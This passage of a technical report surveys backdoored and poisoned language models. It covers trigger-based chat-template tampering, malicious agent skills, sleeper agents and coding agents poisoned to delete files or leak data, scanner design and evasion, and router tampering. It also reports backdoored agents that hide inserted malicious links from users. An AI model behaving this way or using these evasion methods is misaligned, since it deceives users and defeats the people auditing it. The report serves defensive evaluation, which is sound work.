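T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger  
T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

When the trigger is present, the model receives an extra instruction that the user never sees. The instruction is in the position reserved for the system's operator, and chat models learn to obey instructions placed there. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before.

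The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, and with and without the trigger. In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. In the second, the instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker.

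| Result | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | 89.6% | Almost unchanged | 14.8% |
| Visible link in the reply | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Link hidden in a web-page comment | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Encoded link | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The trigger phrase had almost no effect with the clean template either. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80% for links, but this is true only of the visible and hidden links, not the encoded ones. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly answered "a priest" without the backdoor but said "a doctor" with it.

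Templates can also misdirect agents, which is a more serious risk for the coding assistant. The researchers altered the template of a model that runs OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and used the phrase "make it production ready" as the trigger. In five trials without the phrase, the agent built a normal web application. When they added the phrase, it also inserted a link to the attacker's script and did not mention this in its summary. The script stole login data from people who opened the application. In another demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it.

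Success varied more in larger tests. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's rate was lower because it often reached its length limit while reasoning or worked only on the user's task, not because it refused. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. A defence that marks outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction arrives as part of the system's own prompt. On a second set of tasks, one defence cut the success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

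Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face and report that the hub's scanners flagged none. They published a screenshot as evidence for only one of the files, a version of Phi-4. The result is still believable because those scanners look for malware and unsafe pickle instructions, and the altered templates contain neither. The researchers told Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models, about the problem, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper was written.

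A tampered template can change a model's replies even when the weights are unchanged, because the template controls the model's input. Neither a scan of the weights nor a test that loaded them with a clean template would detect the tampering. A hash of the whole GGUF file would differ from that of a clean copy, but the buyer often has no official hash to compare it with because the original developer never published a compressed version.

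Templates are at least readable, so the company can extract the template from its file and compare it line by line with the original developer's. Many publishers change templates for good reasons, so an engineer has to read the differences and look for lines that test what the user wrote and then add instructions. An automatic search for such lines would help with large collections, but an attacker can disguise them.

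### Agent skills and tool servers

The company's programmers may also extend the assistant with skills and tool servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, usually in a file called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. A tool server is a program that offers the agent actions such as searching a database. The agent requests an action by making a tool call, which is a structured request for software to carry it out. Both skills and tool servers can act with whatever access the agent has, so they belong in the AIBOM, each with a version and a hash.

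One malicious skill, math-calculator, appeared to help with arithmetic. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that its script connected to a fixed internet address and let the attacker control the user's computer. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) matched the script to a malicious PyPI package that did the same thing with a different address.

Liu and colleagues found this skill in an audit of 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords, and reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total, and more than half of those came from one attacker. The registries removed all 157. The true number is probably higher, because the containers ran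 for only a minute. In a sample of the unconfirmed skills, 93% contained triggers that had not activated in that time.

*MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar rate. Its scan of about 150,000 skills in seven registries flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them (about 0.27% of all the skills). *Technical Report* (2026) adds 76 cases confirmed by hand in an archive of the ClawHub registry, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything their detectors flagged.

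The registries' own scanners give much higher figures. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, while two other marketplaces flagged 23% and 6%. The researchers examined 2,887 flagged pairs of a skill and its code repository to see whether the skill fitted the project around it. Only 15, or 0.52% of the flagged pairs, still looked suspicious, though an attacker could pass the same check by writing a convincing project. The researchers also found 121 skills in seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over. A company that had fixed the hash of such a skill would notice if an attacker changed the skill.

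### Scanning code and reviewing instructions

The calculator's malicious code was in a script, but a skill can do harm through its instructions alone. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a stock-analysis skill whose text routes every request through an attacker-controlled server. In Liu and colleagues' audit, 84.2% of the flaws in malicious skills were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in separate code files, so a scanner that reads only the scripts would miss most of them. These figures do not mean that most attacks relied on persuasion, because SKILL.md files can contain commands as well as prose.

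Guo and colleagues compared 12 detector set-ups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 popular, presumably harmless skills. The table shows four of them.

| Detector | Code attacks caught | Instruction attacks caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 384 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (language model) | 99.2% | 74.8% | 620 |
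| Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 937 |

Language models caught far more attacks of both kinds because they could compare what a skill does with what it is supposed to do. They also flagged many harmless skills that install software or ask for passwords for good reasons. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks, so the paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on them.

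The choice of test skills can completely change the ranking. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 that came from real registries. Two accounts published 81% of those 703, and most of their skills told the agent to install a fake prerequisite. Most of the other test skills were written by a language model, so they cover more kinds of attack but may not resemble future real attacks.

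Scanners scored lower in *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of ClawHub. It found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two reviewers then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. Of the skills they thought needed a closer look, the language-model scanner had flagged an estimated 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the fixed-rule scanner 22%. These percentages apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly. They are not comparable with Guo and colleagues' figures, because "needs a closer look" is a much broader category than "malicious".

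A review of the instructions alone, by contrast, can miss malicious code in the bundled scripts. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents a detector that reads only the skill's text, and notes that malicious behaviour found only in bundled code needs a separate check. The company should therefore scan the scripts and have an engineer read the instructions to check whether the stated task needs each action. A calculator skill, for example, does not need to contact an internet address.

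Tool servers need the same treatment, but there is less evidence about them. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, collected 10,573 real tools from three public directories and hid malicious functions in 5,727 of them. Existing detectors, including VirusTotal and Cisco's scanner for tool servers, missed many of the malicious tools and raised many false alarms. Each malicious function cost one to three US cents to generate with commercial language models. If a tool runs on someone else's computer, the company may have no code to scan and has to treat the tool as an outside service.

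### An intake procedure for a downloaded model

The company can take its downloaded model through these steps on a separate machine that holds no real credentials.

1. **Download one exact revision, record a hash of every file and check any signature.** This rules out an unnoticed change between testing and use.
2. **Identify each file by its contents, and remove pickle files and scripts that the model does not need.** This rules out attacks through the removed files, including old copies of the weights.
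3. **If the weights exist only as pickle, scan them, open them with a restricted loader and save them as safetensors.** Reject the model if the scanner cannot read it or the loader refuses it. Using only the converted copy rules out pickle code running on the production server. A clean scan alone rules out only attacks that the scanner recognises.
4. **Load the model with custom code switched off.** If it will not load, read the code and approve that exact revision, or choose another model. This rules out running code from the repository that nobody has reviewed.
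5. **Extract the chat template and compare it with the original developer's.** This rules out unexplained additions, provided the original is genuine and the engineer understands every difference.
6. **Repeat the earlier steps for any adapter, and attach it only to the model version chosen for testing.** This rules out unsafe adapter files and untested combinations, but not a backdoor in the adapter's weights.
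7. **Block the network, run the model on sample tasks and record any attempts to connect, start programs or open unrelated files.** This rules out code that acts immediately under those conditions. It does not rule out code that waits.
8. **Record hashes of the final files and let the production server load only those.** This rules out later substitution, unless an attacker can also change the approved list. The model is then ready for tests of its weights.

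## Testing model weights for hidden behaviour

The intake procedure deals with unsafe files, but a model that passes it may still have a backdoor in its weights. Nobody can read billions of weights line by line as an engineer reads a script, so a tester has to run the model, measure its internal activity and look for traces of tampering. How well this works depends on how the attacker made the backdoor.

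### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it copied from the public web. During post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider can try to poison the pretraining text.

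Larger models learn from more text, so they would be harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of their training data. Souly and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. To this text they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a short trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned to associate the trigger with random tokens would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

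In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker could write that many in an afternoon, but would still have to get them into a developer's dataset.

Making a model produce gibberish is a simple attack, and more dangerous behaviour seems to need more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands. The poisoned documents looked like changelogs, forum answers and similar technical prose, and each stated as fact that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. With about 500,000 such documents, or 0.1% of the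 text, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing such a path. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5%. With only 2,500 documents it fell to 1.4%, though that result comes from a single training run.

Larger models were also easier to poison in this experiment. At the same dose, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, but that forecast is based on only three small models. For the coding assistant's owner, the study shows that a publisher's clean post-training may not remove poison from pretraining.

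### Whether further training removes a backdoor

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which gave this kind of backdoor its usual name. They trained models with the two backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused, one that makes the model write insecure code and one that makes it write a hostile sentence. They then tried to remove this behaviour with three standard safety methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and training rewards the better ones. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and train the model against it.

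The backdoors survived all three training methods and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training also taught the models to distinguish the real trigger from the testers' imitations. They stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so a tester might have concluded that the training had worked.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes linear probes, which use a simple weighted sum of a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In tests, such probes scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even when the researchers built them without knowing the trigger. However, a probe can only react when a trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing one before purchase. An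 attacker who knows about a probe might also train the model to evade it.

In the second result, latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, again without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of changing its prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data is less promising. The backdoor in *(A)iSpy* (2026) remained fully intact after five passes through the data and began to weaken only at ten.

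### Poisoned coding agents

A backdoored coding agent can act on its own output, while a backdoored chatbot can only write harmful text. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's programs. In *Kerkoporta*, a 2026 study by Microsoft and Northeastern University, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how reliably this works. They acted as an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it on a model hub.

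The trigger was a string that the agent came across while working, for example in a file. When the backdoor worked, the agent made a tool call that deleted the user's files, leaked every command the user typed, or let the attacker connect to the computer. The researchers tested two models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, on five well-known code repositories not used in training.

This attack needed a high proportion of poisoned examples. It never worked on the new repositories with at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. At one for every four, the success rate was between 33% and 63%, depending on the model and the harmful action. At one for every two, it was between 84% and 95%. A dishonest publisher could poison this much of the data because it controls the whole dataset, but an outsider who slips in a few documents could not.

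Fine-tuning on poisoned examples made the models worse at ordinary programming, which might have exposed the attack. The researchers then added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. On one test of command-line work, poisoning lowered the smaller model's score from 31.0% to 24.1%. The reinforcement learning raised it to 35.6%, and the backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The comparison is unfair to the original model, which had no extra reinforcement learning, but a user choosing between the two on a leaderboard would see only that the poisoned one scored higher.

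The poisoned models' written reasoning mentioned the trigger and the plan to carry out the hidden action. When the researchers left these remarks out of the training examples, the attack's success rate on new repositories fell to 1% or less. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could therefore catch this version of the backdoor, though Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoored model's reasoning looked harmless.

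They also made a backdoor that worked only if the agent program offered a particular tool. In Claude Code with that tool available, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger. It never succeeded without the tool or in a different agent program. The coding assistant's owner should therefore test the model inside the agent program it will run in, with the same tools switched on.

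An attacker may not need to poison training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited a few "dormant" neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's ordinary answers, to make the model output a chosen command when a trigger appeared. In one model with 8 billion parameters, they changed seven neurons using 23 examples. The model then predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in none of the untriggered ones. A larger model was harder to control, predicting the command in 51.0% of triggered cases with so few examples and 83.7% with 2,393. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had discovered the basic technique on its own in February 2026.

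### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 relies on models memorising some of their training data. It needs the model's files but no example of the trigger, and it only runs the model, without retraining it. The scan has four steps.

The scanner first makes the model repeat its training text. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model tends to write one, often copying an example from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. In the researchers' models, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

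Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, keeps short sequences of characters found in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique, called motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner takes the strings from the largest group as candidates and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.

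In the third step, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, a number that should be low if the candidate is a trigger. The loss has three parts.

The first part measures attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt tend to pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling it separately. Let the candidate c have k tokens and the candidate and prompt q together have n tokens. If Aᵢⱼ is the average attention that token i pays to token j, then

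L_attn(c, q) = β × [1 ÷ ((n − k)k)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and β is a constant that the researchers set to 1. This is simply the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.

The second part measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence leaves almost no uncertainty. Let pₜ(w) be the probability of token w at step t of the answer. Then, over S steps,

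L_ent(c, q) = (1 ÷ S) × Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties, where H(pₜ) = −Σ_w pₜ(w) log pₜ(w)

The entropy H is about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. The penalties apply to candidates that only make the model stop early or repeat one token, because these also reduce entropy.

The third part measures divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model writes without the candidate. It then checks how likely those same tokens are when the candidate is present:

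L_div(c, q) = [1 ÷ (S log V)] × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If V is 32,000 and each normal token has a probability of 0.5 with a harmless candidate in front, the loss is about −0.07. If a real trigger cuts those probabilities to 0.001, the loss falls to about −0.67.

The scanner adds the three parts with weights γ, δ and ζ, and averages the result over the prompts:

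L(c) = average over q of [γ L_attn(c, q) + δ L_ent(c, q) + ζ L_div(c, q)]

The scan keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For backdoors with a fixed output, the researchers gave entropy the most weight (0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others). For backdoors that produce insecure code, they gave attention 0.6, because the outputs vary and entropy falls less. A buyer does not know which kind of backdoor to expect, so it would have to run the scan with both settings.

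The last step tests what the ten candidates do. To detect fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It scores from 0 to 1 how similar the answers are to one another, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it has the model write 20 programs and checks them with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

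### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though one came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner did not always need the exact trigger to detect a backdoor. In one of the five insecure-code detections, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs. It missed two of the fixed-output backdoors because the real trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three misses, it ranked other strings above the trigger, often pieces of the hostile sentence that the model had also memorised.

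These results also cast doubt on the false trigger rate of 0.858 that Bullwinkel and colleagues give for one insecure-code model. The scanner detected that model, which means the trigger more than doubled the model's share of insecure programs, but a share of 0.858 cannot double, since it would exceed 1. The figure may be a misprint for 0.0858, though the 20 programs in the scan could have been unusual.

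The detection rates probably overstate how well the scanner would do on a model hub. Half of the training examples for the researchers' own models contained the trigger, which made it easy to memorise. A backdoor planted through a few hundred documents among billions might leak much less. The 41 models are also variants of only seven original models, so they are not 41 independent tests. The paper gives the 13 clean models' results only for the fixed-output test, which leaves the false-alarm rate for insecure code unknown.

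The researchers compared the scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output, relying on the fact that each token of a memorised sentence strongly predicts the next. A language model then judges whether the result is suspicious. ICLScan puts a made-up backdoor into the prompt as a series of examples, because poisoned models pick up such patterns more easily than clean ones. To write these examples, the tester has to know what the real backdoor does.

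| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in every family, and both rivals did worse than their own developers had reported. But the scanner's developers ran the comparison themselves, mostly on models they had poisoned, and such tests tend to favour the testers' own tool. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, not any whole number out of 6 or 12, so it may have been tested on a slightly different set of models. The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner on the two larger families is small enough for this to matter.

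### What an alarm is worth to a buyer

No false alarms in 13 clean models sounds excellent, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 13 tests is

(1 − f)¹³

If the true false-alarm rate were about 21%, the test would still have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a single false alarm.

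As with malicious pickle files, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false, because backdoored models are probably rare. Let r be the share of models with a backdoor and d the share of those that the scanner detects. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is then

rd ÷ [rd + (1 − r)f]

Nobody knows r, the share of models that are backdoored, for public model hubs. Suppose it is one in 1,000 and a company scans 100,000 models with a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors. The scanner finds 88 of the 100 backdoored models and raises the following false alarms.

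| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 100 | 47% |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 10% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 21% | About 21,000 | 0.4% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 11 out of every 12 flagged models would be clean. If the company has other reasons for suspicion, such as an unknown publisher, it might put the risk at one in 50 instead. At the same false-alarm rate, about 64% of flagged models would then have a backdoor.

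A clean scan would reduce the risk of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000, given the figures above and a false-alarm rate of 1%. This applies only to backdoors like those in the tests.

Microsoft's scanner reports the string that caused an alarm, which makes it easy to check whether the alarm is false. An engineer can add the string to the start of several hundred new prompts and see whether the model misbehaves again. Trying the same string on the model it was adapted from would show whether the behaviour is new.

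Testing only the weights gives the engineer less information. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for neurons they had edited themselves, and it flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, fewer than 1% of the models it flagged would be backdoored. The edited models were also made from the same three original models as those used to train the detector, so it might do worse on a model it has not seen.

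Two AI models also inspected each file without any hint about what to look for. GPT-6 Astra called 73% of the edited models tampered. It wrongly said the same of one of the 103 clean models and gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 96 of the clean models but also declared 47 of the 114 edited ones clean. An inspector that raises so few false alarms is useful. But in a related experiment, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI models judging small models from their weights alone could often pick out the suspicious one, yet none found its trigger or described what it did. The company would therefore know that something looked wrong but have no easy way to confirm it.

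### Triggers that the scanner can miss

Microsoft's scanner searches for a repeated string, but some triggers are not strings. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) made models respond to writing styles, such as the language of the Bible or of legal documents. Every model tested with the Bible style inserted the attacker's text in at least 97.0% of triggered answers and at most 2.5% of others, even on tasks outside the training. An attacker could send such a trigger in an ordinary support email. The scanner might still recover the attacker's text if that text is always the same, and a person reading the leaked outputs might notice that unusually many sound biblical.

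A trigger can be independent of the input's content. Syros and colleagues describe MetaBackdoor, in which the attack begins once the input exceeds a certain length. A candidate string would reproduce that trigger only if it happened to make the input long enough.

Other triggers depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, whose Harry Potter backdoor hardly leaked, proposes a different test for these. The tester trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a large, varied set of prompts and looks for the ones where they disagree most. On prompts that set off the Harry Potter backdoor, the disagreement was about 204 standard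 deviations above normal. On near misses it was about 3.7, which could still help a tester find the trigger.

The method does not depend on memorised training text, and an attempt to train a backdoor to evade it also weakened the backdoor. However, it requires a training run for each suspect model and a model that the tester already trusts. The researchers also deliberately included prompts close to the triggers, which a company might not have if it didn't know what to look for. The test also detects political censorship and other hidden behaviour, so testers would still need to find the cause of a large disagreement.

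Tests can also miss a backdoor if they run on a different computing platform from the finished system. *FloatDoor* (2026) presents a model that, given the same prompt, writes exploitable code on one platform and secure code on another. An auditor using the second platform would see nothing wrong. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), the attacker puts part of the backdoor into the hardware. The model alone doesn't contain the complete backdoor, so Microsoft's scanner finds nothing in it. The company should run at least some of its tests on the same rented chips and software that will run the finished assistant.

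Attackers can adapt to any published scanner. Besides training the model to ignore near misses of the trigger, an attacker could use fewer poisoned examples or choose an output that the final test does not measure. In *(A)iSpy*, the backdoors escaped BAIT because they produced single code words, so BAIT had no long sentence to reconstruct. Microsoft's scanner could probably extract little from a model edited as in *Lazare, veni foras*, because the attacker changes some neurons and does not retrain the rest of the model on poisoned text. To check a coding agent, the scanner's final step would also need a new measure, such as a count of unexpected tool calls.

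Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other safeguards. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the coding assistant's owner can scan its downloaded model but not the larger ones behind the router.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners cannot close every gap. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain widely used assumptions in cryptography hold. "Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let D be any test that runs in a reasonable amount of time and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Then

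|Pr[D(clean model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length. In practice, the test does no better than a guess.

They proved this in two settings. In the first, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The attacker can take any classifier and add a hidden step that checks each input for a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the model behaves differently from the original. However, someone who can inspect the model's inner workings might notice the signature check.

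In the second setting, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof for this setting covers much less than the first. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training changes only the output layer. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. A tester could tell the two distributions apart only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The paper has a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

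Neither proof shows that an attacker can train a fully undetectable backdoor into a modern language model. The poisoned models described above all came from ordinary training or small edits, and testers found traces in many of them. Draguns and colleagues came closer to an undetectable backdoor in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) by building a cryptographic check into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Testers with full access could not produce an input that triggered the backdoor, but the researchers acknowledged that the construction itself was not fully undetectable.

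If its cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem does rule out a scanner that works on all kinds of model and guarantees that every model it passes is free of backdoors.

A buyer may not need to find a backdoor to be safe from it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed this for some tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). The simplest example is a model f that is supposed to calculate a linear function and does so correctly on most inputs. Instead of asking for f(x) directly, the user picks a random input r and calculates

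f(x + r) − f(r)

If a function f is linear, the user can compute f(x) by picking a random input r, running the model on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second result from the first. An attacker may have put a trigger in x, but cannot predict x + r or r, each of which looks random on its own. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user repeats it with new random inputs and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

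The method works even if the backdoor is undetectable, and the user doesn't need the weights. But the correct answers must follow a known mathematical structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows of such a structure for requests like "write a login page", so the coding assistant's owner can't use the method to remove the backdoor's effects from the programs the model writes.

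### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

A tester who finds a trigger may still not know whether anyone put it there. The US security company CrowdStrike faced this problem in an experiment it published in November 2025. Its researchers gave more than 30,000 coding prompts to the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company whose products some governments have restricted. Some prompts included details irrelevant to the programming, such as who the software was for or where they were based.

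Without such details, the model wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also built a web application for a Uyghur community centre without proper login checks, so strangers could reach its users' data. A similar application for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

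The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases. Its reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the program, followed by a refusal. CrowdStrike used the downloaded model, so the refusals must have come from the weights and not from filtering on DeepSeek's servers.

The pattern resembles a backdoor because political words change the security of the code, but the effect is weaker than in models deliberately trained to have one. The insecure-code backdoors in Microsoft's experiments worked about 90% of the time. An attacker who wanted to sabotage Tibetan software would gain little from a model that wrote flawed code 27.2% of the time for Tibet and 19% of the time for everyone else. CrowdStrike also tried many combinations of details, and the most striking of many results often shrinks when someone repeats the test.

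CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training to follow Chinese political rules had given the model negative associations with certain words, which affected unrelated work. Other researchers have seen narrow training change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, but CrowdStrike did not test this explanation on DeepSeek-R1. A weak effect does not rule out a backdoor designed to be deniable. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence from outside the model, such as poisoned training examples, instructions to staff or records of who approved the data.

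The coding assistant's owner can act without knowing the cause, because insecure code is a problem either way. The owner can add the names of its own customers, industries and countries to a set of programming prompts, and compare the share of insecure programs with and without them. With about 400 prompts in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike found. With only 20 or 30, it would probably miss it.

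## Checking models reached through third-party APIs

The coding assistant's owner doesn't have the files for the larger models behind its API router, so it can't scan them. It can only send requests and try to judge whether the replies are genuine.

### What happens to a request inside a router

Suppose a programmer asks the assistant to fix a program that won't build, and the assistant passes the job to one of the larger models.

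1. The assistant sends the router the programmer's request, the relevant code, a list of tools the model may call, and the company's router key. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects all of this on its way to the router.
2. The router decrypts the request and checks the key. It then chooses a provider, attaches its own key for that provider, and opens a second encrypted connection.
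3. The provider's model replies with a tool call, such as a command to install a software package. The provider encrypts this reply for the router, not for the company.
4. The router decrypts the reply, counts the tokens for billing, encrypts the reply again and sends it to the assistant.
5. The assistant runs the command on the programmer's computer, with the programmer's permissions.

As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the router holds the whole exchange in readable form by design. A dishonest operator can read it without breaking any encryption, because the customer chose to send its requests through the router. If the assistant has read a settings file that contains a password, the password passes through the router too.

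In step 4 the operator can also change the command, for example by replacing the package's name with a nearly identical one that an attacker has registered. The altered tool call still has the correct format, and the assistant has no original to compare it with.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents would resist such changes. The researchers wrote 400 malicious alterations and sent them through their own router to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The crudest alterations replaced the model's whole reply with a malicious tool call. Others added a malicious call to the genuine ones, and some of these also rewrote the model's explanation to match. The most elaborate had the model itself regenerate the reply so that the wording resembled its own. Without extra protection, all four agents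 had a defence success rate of 0% against every type. A list of permitted actions and a review by a second language model both helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks.

### Malicious routers on the open market

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that do this in practice. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who audited agent skills.) The team bought access to 28 routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities.

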